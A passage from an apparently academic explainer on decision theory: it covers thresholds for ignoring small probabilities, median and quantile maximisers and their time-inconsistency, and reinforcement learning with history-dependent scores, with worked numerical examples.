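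Proposed thresholds for ignoring a chance vary enormously. In the eighteenth century, Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that possibility. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. In 2019, the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Lewis (2023), in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", points out that people routinely insure or guard against one-in-a-million risks, which counts against Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds because both would ignore such risks. But an agent with Monton's threshold is still vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. If its utility has no limit, it will give up any sure benefit for a chance just above 1 in 2 quadrillion of a sufficiently large one.

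Naive Discounting can also recommend a dominated choice within a single decision. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, imagine an analyst comparing two playground paints that are identical except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer. If that chance is below the threshold, the analyst must rank the paints as equally good.

The agent could use small probabilities to break ties, but Kosonen shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the threshold is 3%, and compare:

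| Option | Chance of $10 | Chance of $100 | Value after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | $5.05 |
| B | 49% | 2% | $5.00 |

B is the same as A except that one percentage point of probability moves from the $10 prize to the $100 prize, so B dominates A. But if we ignore the $100 prizes, A has the higher value.

Tail Discounting avoids this problem by sorting outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small share of the probability at each end. If the agent ignores larger and larger shares, eventually only the median remains.

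Pruss (2023) describes a further oddity that arises when an agent has only a chance of receiving an offer. Suppose the agent ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000, and an offer carries a 40% chance of losing $1 million and a 60% chance of winning $1. Anyone should refuse it. But the agent would accept a 1-in-5,000 chance of receiving this offer, because it ignores the resulting 0.8-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million and counts the 1.2-in-10,000 chance of winning $1.

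### A risk ignored 20,000 times

Suppose an agent faces an independent 1-in-10,000 risk of death each day, and could remove that day's risk with a one-minute precaution. If it ignores risks of 1 in 10,000 or less and considers each day separately, it never takes the precaution.

The chance that it survives 20,000 such days, or about 55 years, is

(1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.135.

The agent therefore dies with a probability of about 86%. All 20,000 precautions together would have taken about two weeks.

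This agent uses Buffon's threshold. It may be sensible for a 56-year-old man not to worry about dying today if worrying won't help, but that doesn't make it sensible to skip an easy precaution.

A lower threshold delays the harm. With Monton's threshold, an agent could ignore a thousand risks of death every day for 20,000 days and still have only about a 1-in-100-million chance of dying from them. But if eight billion people did this, about 80 of them would die from the risks they ignored.

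The same thing can happen with gains. Pruss (2022) imagines someone who lives forever and is regularly offered the same small chance of a gigantic benefit. If they dismiss the chance every time, they almost surely miss out on infinite value. He suggests ignoring improbable extremes only when comparing whole policies, since a policy of always accepting is very likely to succeed eventually.

### The seat-belt argument

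In *Median utility rather than mean?*, Armstrong (2015) defends the median in a similar way. He concedes that using it leads to ridiculous choices when an agent considers a small risk alone, but argues that the choices improve when the agent considers all its risks together.

Suppose each car journey carries an independent 1/Ω risk of a death that a seat belt would prevent, where Ω is a large number. Fastening the belt is a trivial nuisance, and no amount of this nuisance is as bad as dying. If you make fewer than Ω/2 journeys in your life, you can leave the belt off every time and still be more likely than not to survive them all. Your median outcome is then to survive without ever fastening a belt. This is the best possible outcome, so under the median rule you should never wear one.

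But you also have to decide whether to look before crossing the street, whether to walk close to the edge of tall buildings and whether to provoke your co-workers into fights. Armstrong supposes for simplicity that each careless choice carries the same 1/Ω risk of death, and that you face ρΩ such choices in your life, with ρ well above 1. If you are always careless, your median outcome is death. The policy with the best median outcome is to take precautions in roughly (ρ − 0.5)Ω of the choices and be careless in the rest.

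For the agent with 20,000 dangerous days, Ω is 10,000 and ρ is 2, so Armstrong's approximation lets it skip 5,000 precautions. He simply adds up the risks. The exact number of unprotected days, k, must satisfy

(1 − 1/10,000)ᵏ > ½,

which allows k to be as high as 6,931. The agent takes precautions on the other 13,069 days, about 65% of the total, but its chance of dying is still just under 50%. Armstrong acknowledges that a median maximiser can make nearly the same decisions as an expected utility maximiser and still get a much worse result.

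The median does better when results add up, as Armstrong's theorem about many gambles would suggest. Suppose a deal costs 30 cents and has a 40% chance of paying $1. A median maximiser refuses a single deal, because it will probably lose 30 cents. But a hundred such deals have a median profit of $10, so it accepts nearly all of them. Armstrong calculates that in cases like this, the average loss from using the median is always less than a dollar.

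### Postponing the precautions

In the 20,000-day example, the median rule determines how many days to leave unprotected, but not which ones. Suppose the agent prefers to put off effort, so it decides to leave the first 6,931 days unprotected and take precautions after that.

If it survives those days, it has 13,069 left. The risks it has already survived can't kill it now, so if it makes a new plan, it can leave another 6,931 days unprotected, and it puts these first too. If it survives again, it has 6,138 days left. Leaving all of them unprotected carries a 46% risk of death, so it decides that it needs no precautions.

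This agent plans to take precautions on most days but never takes one. At the start, it rejected a life without precautions because the median result was death, yet it ends up following that policy. It is time-inconsistent because it departs from its plan even though the plan covered the possibility of surviving the first 6,931 days.

The damage depends on which days it leaves unprotected:

| What the agent does | Days unprotected if it lives | Chance of death |
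|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its first plan | 6,931 | 50% |
| Replans, with precautions first | 6,931 | 50% |
| Replans daily, with unprotected days chosen at random | about 14,300 | 76% |
| Replans, with unprotected days first | 20,000 | 86% |

If the agent takes its precautions first, replanning does no harm, because it has used none of its allowed unprotected days when it reaches the last 6,931 days. But the median rule gives it no reason to choose this order.

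Pruss's suggestion faces the same difficulty. Suppose an agent ignores risks of 1 in 10,000 or less, but applies this threshold to the total risk over its remaining life. It would never plan to skip every precaution. But skipping only today's precaution carries a total risk of 1 in 10,000, which it ignores, so it plans to start taking precautions tomorrow. Tomorrow it will reason the same way. Considering all its future decisions together doesn't help unless it also keeps to its plan or counts the risks it has already run. Armstrong intends the agent to choose a policy once for its whole life, so his argument doesn't apply to an agent that keeps replanning.

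### What the median leaves out

Armstrong tries to reduce the 50% chance of death by adding injuries to the example. If the agent also cares about avoiding light injuries, it will accept at most a 50% chance of suffering any harm. Light injuries are much more common than deaths, so he argues that this limit keeps the risk of death low.

A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that the median rule is indifferent between a 49% chance of death and a 49% chance of a light injury, all else being equal. Armstrong's argument therefore works only if the precautions that prevent light injuries also prevent deaths. If preventing deaths takes extra effort, the agent may skip it. Once an accident has put the agent in the worse half of its possible lives, the agent has no reason under the median rule to stop things from getting worse.

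The same reader gave the example of house insurance. Most houses never burn down, so in the median case insurance is a waste of money. Armstrong answered that we should consider the agent's other financial decisions too. This helps a little. Suppose the agent's other finances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $50,000, and it has a 1% chance of losing a $300,000 house. The risk of fire lowers its median wealth by about $633, so it would pay up to that amount for full insurance. But the average loss is $3,000, and if the house were worth $3 million, the agent would still pay only $633.

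The reader also objected that Armstrong's argument relies on the assumption that utility is the sum of the effects of separate decisions, when real decisions interact in more complicated ways. Armstrong denied that he needed this assumption, but admitted he didn't know whether such interactions would make the median perform better or worse. In the examples, the median works well for the hundred small deals, where the results add up, but badly for the daily risk of death, where one bad result makes all the others irrelevant.

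A median maximiser refuses to pay Pascal's mugger for the same reason it refuses to wear a seat belt. Considered alone, each offers an unlikely benefit for a small sacrifice. That is a bad reason not to wear a seat belt, so even the refusal to pay the mugger is less impressive than it looks. Armstrong accepts that a median maximiser would pay if it met enough independent muggers, and thinks it should. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping his promise, it would need to meet about 693 million of them and hand over nearly $3.5 billion, which few people could afford.

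### Between the median and the mean

The day after his post on the median, Armstrong suggested a compromise in *Mean of quantiles* (2015). A quantile is the result at a given point in a distribution, counting up from the worst, and the median is the quantile at 50%. Averaging many quantiles uses much more of the distribution than the median does, but still leaves out the most extreme results.

For example, an agent could average the results at 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. It would notice a 49% risk of death, since death would be the result at nearly half of these points. With 20,000 dangerous days, it could leave only 100 unprotected before its risk of death reached 1%. This is far better than leaving 6,931 unprotected, but if the agent puts those 100 days first and replans whenever they run out, it still never takes a precaution.

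Another reader proposed imagining many samples of n independent draws from the gamble, averaging each sample, and taking the median of those averages. With n = 1 this is the gamble's median, and as n grows it approaches the mean. The result is the agent's typical average outcome if it faced the same decision n times. With n = 10,000, about 63% of samples for a day without the precaution would contain at least one death. An agent that considers death bad enough would then take the precaution every day, without needing a plan for the other days.

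But an agent that takes a 1-in-10,000 risk of death seriously in this way must also take seriously a mugger with a 1-in-10,000 chance of telling the truth. The reader admitted that there is no objective way to choose n. So this rule replaces one threshold with another, though the new one has a clearer meaning.

### Which decisions belong together?

According to Kosonen, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that ignoring small probabilities causes trouble when an agent makes choices over time. N. J. J. Smith and Monton both replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. Smith thinks ignoring small probabilities is rationally permissible, and Monton thinks it is required. On their view, the person with 20,000 dangerous days should consider the risk of the whole habit, rather than ask whether today's risk is negligible.

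This reply gives the right answer in that case, but it needs an account of which choices are relevantly similar. Fastening a seat belt today is clearly similar to fastening it tomorrow, but it's less clear whether it is similar to looking before crossing the street. Armstrong's argument requires the agent to group these choices together, because there may be too few car journeys in a life for wearing a belt to raise the median. If the group includes only future choices, the agent can still postpone its precautions forever.

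Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no way of grouping decisions makes it reasonable to ignore risks below a threshold. Suppose that a one-in-a-million risk of death is negligible when it affects no more than 10,000 people. A thousand towns of 10,000 people each decide whether to allow a chemical that exposes every resident to this risk. Each town ignores its roughly 1% chance of a death and allows the chemical. Together they should expect ten deaths, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. This result is a problem for anyone who thinks negligible risks are ones that won't make a difference.

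A regulator could instead apply the threshold to the whole population over time, but would then have to predict how many people the chemical will affect and which other chemicals they will be exposed to. Ordinary decision makers can't do this, and ignoring small risks was supposed to make their work easier. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that we should abandon the threshold. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), they respond to Aven and Seif, who defend the threshold as a useful way to handle risk in practice.

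Martin Smith (not N. J. J. Smith) proposes in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) that whether agents should ignore a possibility depends on how abnormal it is, rather than how improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) reject this version of the de minimis principle too, in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*

Kosonen considers what happens when different people make the decisions. In one example, an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and there are 50,000 defence systems, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of stopping it at a small cost. Using them all would almost certainly save the planet. But if each operator ignores the chance that their own system will work, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

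The operators could avoid this by considering what they can achieve together. But then whether an operator should fire depends on how many other systems there are, even distant ones the operator can't influence. An operator should do nothing if theirs is the only system but fire if it is one of 50,000, although its chance of stopping the asteroid is the same in both cases. Kosonen counts this as a drawback. She adds that grouping similar choices doesn't protect an agent against every money pump.

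An expected utility maximiser doesn't need to group the daily risks. Suppose it values its life by the number of minutes it can expect to enjoy. On any day, the precaution takes one minute and saves, on average, one ten-thousandth of the life it has left. It should take the precaution every day until it has about a week (10,000 minutes) left, even if it considers each day separately and replans every morning.

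## Scores that depend on the whole history

Unlike a median maximiser, someone who values a holiday by its best day takes an ordinary expectation, but of the best day's value rather than the sum over all the days. Their choice between the same two options may depend on what has already happened, which can look inconsistent but needn't be.

Let a history be the full list of what happens to the agent, and let f be any function that gives each history a number. An agent that maximises the expected value of f satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with histories as the outcomes. It also keeps to its plans. Suppose that h₁, h₂ and so on are the things that might have happened by the time of some later decision. The expected score of a plan is

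E[f] = P(h₁)·E[f | h₁] + P(h₂)·E[f | h₂] + …

What the agent plans to do after h₁ affects only the first term, so the best plan includes the choice with the highest E[f | h₁]. If h₁ then happens, the agent compares its options by the same number and makes the choice it planned. (The median of an uncertain total doesn't split up like this, so the argument doesn't help a median maximiser.)

### When only the best reward counts

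Suppose an agent scores its history by the largest single reward in it. It has already received 5, and in its last decision it must choose between a sure 4 and a 30% chance of 8, otherwise nothing. Scored alone, the sure 4 wins, because the gamble is worth only 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. But a 4 can't improve on the 5 the agent already has, so taking it leaves the score at 5. The gamble gives

0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9,

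so the agent should gamble. If its earlier reward had been 1, the gamble would have given only 3.1, and it should have taken the sure 4.

The agent can plan for both cases. Suppose its first reward is equally likely to be 5 or 1:

| Policy | Score after a 5 | Score after a 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Always gamble | 5.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Gamble after a 5, take the sure 4 after a 1 | 5.9 | 4 | 4.95 |

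The agent is following the policy it would have chosen at the start, though someone who watched only the second decision might think it kept changing its mind. An agent that scores each decision separately always takes the sure 4 and does worse by this measure.

The best-reward agent does badly if we judge it by the sum of its rewards. Gambling lowers that sum by 1.6 on average. Once the agent has received an 8, it is indifferent to giving up every later reward of 8 or less, so a trader could take a great deal from it. But these trades don't lower the agent's own score, so they are a loss only if it cares about something besides its best reward.

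Other scores that depend on the whole history can make an agent choose less money over more. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Returns of 1% and 3% average 2% with a standard deviation of 1%, for a ratio of 2. Returns of 1% and 9% average 5% with a standard deviation of 4%, for a ratio of 1.25. An agent that has earned 1% and wants the highest ratio over two periods will therefore prefer a sure 3% to a sure 9%. The agent is time-consistent, but its choice is dominated for anyone who prefers more money to less.

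### Making the past part of the present

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, usually models a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on the current state and action. The standard methods search for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

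Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, show how to convert a problem with any other function f of the rewards into this form. They replace the reward at each step with the change it makes to the score:

new reward at step t = f(r₀, …, rₜ) − f(r₀, …, rₜ₋₁).

In the sum of the new rewards, each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final score remains. To calculate each new reward, the agent needs some information about its past rewards. Nägele and colleagues call this information h and add it to the state. They prove that every policy has the same expected score in both versions of the problem, so both have the same best policy.

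For the best-reward agent, h is the largest reward so far, and a reward of r is replaced by max(0, r − h). When h is 5, the sure 4 adds nothing, and the gamble has a 30% chance of adding 3. The gamble therefore adds 0.9 on average, which is the difference between 5.9 and 5.

Nägele and colleagues use a small example to show why the agent needs h. The agent's goal is to maximise the smaller of two rewards. The first is 1 or −1, with equal chances. The agent then chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2. After a 1, it should gamble. After a −1, it should take the 0, because the gamble can't raise the smaller reward above −1 but could lower it to −2. This policy averages −0.15. An earlier method by Cui and Yu, which doesn't record the first reward, always takes the sure 0 and averages −0.5, which is worse than the −0.2 from always gambling.

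Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, had already dealt with chance in the special case where the score is the largest reward, but their method requires changes to the learning algorithm. Nägele and colleagues change only the states and rewards that the algorithm receives.

An agent with a cumulative utility fits the same scheme, with its running total as h. The new reward is then u(r₁ + r₂) − u(r₁), which is Megiddo's utility for a second payment. As *AETDICE* (2026) points out, the past total drops out of this formula if u is linear, so the agent doesn't need to remember it.

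An agent using the new rewards still has to maximise the sum of all of them, not just the next one. Suppose a best-reward agent has received nothing so far and will get a 4 tomorrow whatever it does. Today it can take a sure 4 or a 30% chance of 8. The sure 4 gives the higher new reward today, since the gamble's average is only 2.4. But if the agent takes it, tomorrow's 4 adds nothing and its score is 4. If it gambles, its expected score is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2.

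### How much the agent has to remember

An agent could always remember its entire list of rewards, but the list grows with every step. Nägele and colleagues show that many useful scores need far less:

| Score | What the agent remembers | New reward for a reward of r |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reward | Largest so far, h | max(0, r − h) |
| Smallest reward | Smallest so far, h | min(0, r − h) |
| Product of the rewards | Product so far | Change in the product |
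| Average reward | Total and number of rewards so far | Change in the average |
| Sharpe ratio | Average, average square and number of rewards so far | Change in the ratio |
| Highest running total | How far the current total is below its peak, h | max(0, r − h) |

(For the first two scores, the first reward counts in full.)

The memory can stay the same size if the agent can update it and calculate the new reward using only the memory's previous contents and the latest reward. Nägele and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. If f depends only on the number of steps and on k running quantities, such as sums, products, maxima or minima, then k + 1 numbers are enough.

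The median of the rewards in a history doesn't meet this condition. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* that no method can compute it exactly in a single pass with fixed-size memory. An agent that kept the whole list of rewards could still maximise the expected median.

Sometimes the agent doesn't know what it should remember. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. If its state doesn't record unserved requests, the robot may learn to make coffee all the time or never. Their algorithms learn from experience which histories lead to a reward and add the relevant information to the state.

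### Does the exact score work better in practice?

In most of their experiments, Nägele and colleagues compared agents trained on an exact history score with agents trained on a sum that approximates it. In one task, agents had to land a simulated spacecraft without letting it go too fast. One group was penalized for the highest speed of the flight, and the other was penalized at every step for the square of the current speed. The first group consistently achieved a better trade-off between a low top speed and a good landing.

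The results for investment were less encouraging, because agents that maximised the exact Sharpe ratio did better only in the training years. Agents divided money among 11 sectors of the American stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. In the training years, those with the exact objective averaged 13.33, compared with 10.51 for those that used the usual approximation. In later test years, the averages were 0.51 and 0.53.

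In other tasks, an agent changes an object step by step to reduce some quantity, such as a measure of the object's complexity. If the agent's score is the sum of the reductions, it depends only on the quantity's final value. Nägele and colleagues instead based the score on the lowest value reached at any point, so the agent loses nothing by trying a route that raises the quantity at first, and it doesn't need to learn when to stop. When the task was to simplify diagrams of quantum processes, agents scored by the sum needed about twice as much training to reach the best performance as agents scored by the lowest value.

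The benefit varied between tasks. Scoring the lowest cost raised average performance over training by between 3% and 62% when agents designed programs to prepare the states used in quantum error correction, but made almost no difference when agents searched for new error-correction codes. Nägele and colleagues also found that learning could start slowly when each attempt lasted many hundreds of steps, perhaps because the agent received no reward for almost all of it.

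### Work since 2025

Tang and colleagues calculate the score backwards from the end, without adding anything to the state. If the score is the largest reward, for example, it is either the first reward or the largest of the rest. The average and the Sharpe ratio have similar formulas. The agent learns to predict the relevant quantities for the rewards still to come, and doesn't record the ones it has received.

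In the same investment task, they report a test Sharpe ratio of 1.12, compared with 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' method. But the standard deviations across five runs were 0.92 and 0.79, so this is weak evidence that their own method is better. Their spacecraft experiment shows the danger of choosing the wrong score. An agent that maximised its total reward minus the variance of its rewards stayed in the air until the mission ended, because landing and crashing both bring extreme rewards, which increase the variance.

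Leaving out the past can also bring back time-inconsistency. Suppose an agent wants the highest average reward. It first receives 10, then chooses between a single reward of 4 and two rewards of 5. Over the whole history, the single reward is better, with an average of 7 against about 6.67. If the agent considers only the rewards still to come, the two rewards are better, with an average of 5 against 4. No policy in this example is optimal as Tang and colleagues define it, which requires the policy to be best from every state, judged by the rewards from that state onwards.

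Chance causes a further problem, because the agent that already has a 5 would take the sure 4 if it compared only the expected largest reward still to come. Tang and colleagues extend their formulas to uncertain environments but leave a full investigation to future work.

Most of the other recent work adds the past to the state. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues add a running total of rewards, which they call stock. They trace the idea to Bäuerle and Ott (2011) and to a similar suggestion by Kreps (1977). They used stock to train a single agent to play the video game Pong and finish with whichever score they specified within a certain range.

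The method also covers some rules that don't maximise expected utility, such as maximising the average of the worst few per cent of results. For this rule, the agent starts with a carefully chosen amount of stock, which fixes in advance what counts as a bad result. From then on it maximises an ordinary expected utility.

The same technique also helps when an agent has several goals. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the fairest action in a given state depends on the rewards each goal has already received. The paper adds those rewards to the state, which restores an ordinary decision process.

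But an agent that relies on its past rewards has to keep observing them even after training, as Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. A robot might train with motion sensors and thermal cameras that measure its rewards, then have to work without them.

They give an example in which an agent has two goals and its score is the smaller of its two totals. The agent first receives 4 towards one goal or the other, with equal probability, and then chooses which goal receives another 4. If it knows where the first 4 went, it always scores 4. If it doesn't, it guesses right half the time and averages 2. A learned model of the rewards can't help, because it would predict the average first reward, which is 2 towards each goal.

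Vamplew and Foale then add a route that always gives 3 towards each goal. An agent that will see its rewards should avoid this route because it can score 4 elsewhere, but an agent that won't see them should take it. The best policy therefore depends on what the agent will be able to remember, so they recommend training it with the same information it will have when it is used.

### When rewards can simply be added

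Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, ask which of an agent's preferences a sum of rewards can represent. They start with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, applied to gambles over histories. These axioms give each history a utility but don't require any relation between the utilities of different histories. Three further axioms each add structure to the utility. Here t is a first step, τ is the history that follows it, and an empty history has utility 0.

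| Further axiom | Form of the utility |
|---|---|
| None | Any number for each history |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)·u(τ), with m(t) above 0 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(τ) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(final state) − φ(first state) |

Memorylessness requires that the agent's preferences between possible futures from its current state never depend on how it got there. The past can change how much the future matters, through the multiplier m(t), but this affects every future equally, so it doesn't change how the agent ranks them.

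If an agent cares only about its total money, and the state doesn't record how much it has, memorylessness amounts to constant absolute risk aversion. Past winnings must not affect its choices between later gambles. Exponential utility fits the formula exactly. If u(x) = 1 − exp(−ax), then

u(x + y) = u(x) + exp(−ax)·u(y),

so the multiplier after winning x dollars is exp(−ax).

Additivity is a stronger condition. Suppose two prospects each have a probability p of the same past, followed by different futures, and may also differ in what happens with the remaining probability. Additivity requires that the agent's preference between them stay the same if we replace that past in both with another that ends in the same state. So the past can't affect even how much better one future is than another, which means m(t) must be 1.

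A two-day holiday shows how preferences can be memoryless without being additive. An exciting first day is worth 2 and a quiet one is worth 1, but the exciting day leaves you so tired that the second day counts for only 40% of its usual value. The second day is usually worth 4 if you go to the beach and 3 if you visit a museum. The beach is better after either first day, so these preferences are memoryless. But the exciting day followed by the beach is worth 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.6, while the quiet day followed by the museum is worth 1 + 3 = 4. Additive preferences would rank the exciting day and the beach higher, because each is worth more on its own than the alternative for that day.

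A path-oblivious agent cares only about where it starts and finishes. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess as an example and contrast it with gymnastics, where judges score the whole routine. The sum of cost reductions in Nägele and colleagues' search problems also depends only on the start and finish, because it equals the first cost minus the last.

The best-reward agent violates memorylessness, since it prefers the sure 4 when it has received nothing and the gamble when it has received a 5. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding more information about the past to the state in such cases. If the state includes the largest reward so far, the utility of any history is that number's final value minus its first value. The agent's preferences are the same as before, but they now satisfy path-obliviousness, the strongest of the axioms.

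The axioms therefore restrict an agent only once we have decided what the state may include. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also note that for any policy that selects a definite action in each state, we can define a reward of +1 for taking that action and −1 for any other. An agent that follows the policy then maximises its expected sum of rewards, however foolish the policy is.

### Can any behaviour be rational?

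This freedom threatens money pump arguments. Alex, who paid three dollars to swap computers until he had his original one back, seems irrational if the outcome is just a computer and an amount of money. If the outcome is his whole history, paying may have been rational because he may have enjoyed the swaps. On the discussion site LessWrong, the commenter fbacus accepts that an agent who is happy to pay forever to go round in a circle is rational according to orthodox decision theory.

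Some people who pay repeatedly for the same things are not being exploited. fbacus imagines someone who likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays $1 to change shirts every Saturday and Monday. They spend $104 a year and keep returning to the shirt they started with, but they get to wear the shirt they want each day. If we described the outcomes only as "red shirt" and "green shirt", we would wrongly conclude that their preferences reversed twice a week.

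fbacus then changes the example to show that money pumps can survive when outcomes are histories. Suppose this person also prefers yellow to red on weekdays, and green to yellow. They have a ticket for a red shirt next Monday. They swap it for a yellow ticket, swap that for a green one, and pay $1 to swap the green ticket for a red one. On Monday they wear the same shirt they would have worn anyway, and they have a dollar less. All the trades concern the same Monday, so the day of the week can't excuse them.

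This argument assumes that the person cares only about which shirt they wear each day and how much money they have. If they also enjoy trading tickets, their loss disappears again. fbacus says that a money pump argument must therefore require that the agent's earlier choices in the sequence don't themselves affect which histories it prefers. Without some such limit, we can describe every apparent victim as someone who wanted exactly what happened, so the argument can't show that anyone is irrational.

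The drawback of this limit is that it makes the argument depend on a claim about what the agent cares about. But we can often test such a claim by offering other choices. If Alex enjoys swapping computers, he should also be willing to pay to swap two identical ones. If he refuses, the enjoyment is probably just an excuse. fbacus points out that if Alex does enjoy going round in a circle, we can treat each trip round as a good in its own right and ask whether his preferences about future trips are circular.

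By Camara's standard, people who chose Tversky and Kahneman's dominated pair, A and D, could be rational if they cared about the result of each decision rather than the total. But if they did, we would expect at least some people to choose that pair even when shown the totals, and nobody did in Rabin and Weizsäcker's London experiment.

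## Preferences that reverse partway through a sequence

An agent that maximises the expected score of its whole history keeps to its plans, because it uses the same score throughout. The loss-averse agent that refused one of Samuelson's bets but accepted two can abandon a plan even though nothing has happened that it hadn't allowed for, and so can a median maximiser.

### Leaving after the first bet

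The loss-averse agent weights each dollar it loses 2.5 times as heavily as a dollar it gains. It therefore scores a single bet at −25 and refuses it, but scores a pair of bets at +25 and accepts them.

Suppose the agent can leave after the first toss. If it now measures gains and losses from what it has at that point, the second bet is again an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and again scores −25. The agent therefore wants to leave, whether it has won or lost. It accepted two bets but plays only one, and it would have refused a single bet at the start.

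The table compares its scores at this point with the scores it would give if it still counted from its original starting point.

| First toss | Original start: leave | Original start: play on | New start: leave | New start: play on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won $200 | 200 | **250** | **0** | −25 |
| Lost $100 | −250 | **−200** | **0** | −25 |

If the agent measures gains and losses from its original starting point, it should play on whether it won or lost the first bet. If it won, it can't end up with an overall loss, so its dislike of losses no longer affects its choice. If it lost, winning the second bet would erase a loss that counts two and a half times as much as an equal gain.

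The reversal happens because the agent resets its starting point when a new decision begins. An agent with a fixed starting point maximises the expected utility of its total, however loss-averse it is, and plays both bets as planned, so loss aversion alone doesn't cause the reversal.

The agent's preference reverses only if its starting point moves most of the way to its new wealth. After winning $200, the agent leaves only if its starting point has risen by more than about $167, and after losing $100, only if it has fallen by more than about $67. Someone who still partly thinks of their winnings as the casino's money might keep playing.

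A sophisticated agent predicts that it will leave, realises that the offer amounts to a single bet, and refuses. To get the pair of bets it wanted, the agent must either be unable to leave, as Samuelson's colleague would have been, or carry out its plan even when it would prefer to leave.

### A branch that can no longer happen

A median maximiser can reverse its plans even if its starting point stays the same. Suppose it has a 40% chance of getting nothing and otherwise chooses between a sure $100 and a 60% chance of $1,000.

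If it plans to gamble, its chance of winning the $1,000 is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so its median result is nothing. If it plans to take the $100, it has a 60% chance of getting it, so its median is $100. But if it gets as far as the choice, the gamble has the higher median:

| When the agent compares them | Sure $100 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first draw | **$100** | $0 |
| At the choice | $100 | **$1,000** |

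The prizes and the odds of the gamble are the same at both times. The only difference is that the agent no longer has a 40% chance of missing the choice.

The median is the lowest result left after setting aside the worst half of the probability. Before the draw, the 40% chance of missing the choice takes up 40 of those 50 percentage points. The remaining 10 points are a sixth of the 60 in which the agent gets to choose, so the agent can ignore only the worst sixth of the gamble's results. The gamble pays nothing 40% of the time, so the median is $0. Once the agent reaches the choice, it can ignore the worst half of the gamble's results, including every case where the gamble pays nothing, so the median is $1,000.

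Now suppose the agent would have received $2,000 instead of nothing if it had missed the choice. The worst half of the probability would then come entirely from the cases where it gets to choose. The agent could ignore the worst five sixths of the gamble's results and would plan to gamble from the start. So the plan it prefers depends on the payoff in a branch that will be impossible by the time it acts.

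This violates the independence axiom, because mixing the same 40% chance of nothing into both options changes which one the agent prefers. An expected utility maximiser avoids the problem because the branch that gives nothing adds the same amount to the score of both plans. The agent that kept postponing its precautions had the same problem, because each time it made a new plan, it stopped counting the deaths it had already escaped.

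A median maximiser may even know in advance that it will reverse its preference whatever happens. Suppose it will soon receive either good news, with a probability of 55%, or bad news. It can choose between these two options:

| Option | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% chance of $1,000 | 60% chance of $200 |
| Y | Sure $900 | Sure $100 |

Before the news, Y has a median of $900. X has a 33% chance of paying $1,000, a 27% chance of paying $200 and a 40% chance of paying nothing, so its median is $200 and the agent prefers Y. But after good news, the median is $1,000 for X and $900 for Y. After bad news, it is $200 for X and $100 for Y, so the agent will want to switch to X either way.

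De Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, use a different example to prove that the preferences of an agent that maximises a quantile can reverse in this way. Such a reversal violates the principle Stefánsson calls event-wise dominance, which requires an agent to prefer X now if it would prefer X after every possible piece of news.

### Why backward calculation fails

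The usual way to plan a series of decisions is to begin with the last one. We find its best option, replace the decision with the value of that option, and then do the same for the decision before it.

This gives the wrong answer for the median maximiser. At the choice, the gamble has a median of $1,000. If we replace the choice with $1,000, the agent has a 60% chance of $1,000 and a 40% chance of nothing, which also has a median of $1,000. The calculation therefore selects the gamble and values the plan at $1,000, but the plan's true median is zero.

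The method works for averages because the average of a set of averages, weighted by probability, is the overall average. The gamble is worth $600 on average, and a 60% chance of $600 is worth $360, the same as a 36% chance of $1,000. Medians and other quantiles don't combine this way.

De Castro and Galvao illustrate this with four equally likely results: 1, 2, 3 and 4. Counting up from the worst result, the 60% quantile is 3. If the agent first learns whether the result is in the lower or upper pair, the 60% quantile is 2 for the lower pair and 4 for the upper pair. The 60% quantile of an even chance of 2 or 4 is 4, rather than the 3 found for all four results together.

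In *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017) show how to repair the calculation for agents that want to maximise some quantile of their total reward. For example, a doctor might want the treatment plan that maximises the result a patient has at least a 90% chance of reaching. At each later decision, the agent has to work out the best option for every quantile level, not only the level it started with.

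The agent can then share out the probability it is allowed to ignore. Suppose it is maximising the quantile at level τ, and branch i has probability pᵢ. It chooses a level qᵢ for each branch so that

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … ≤ τ,

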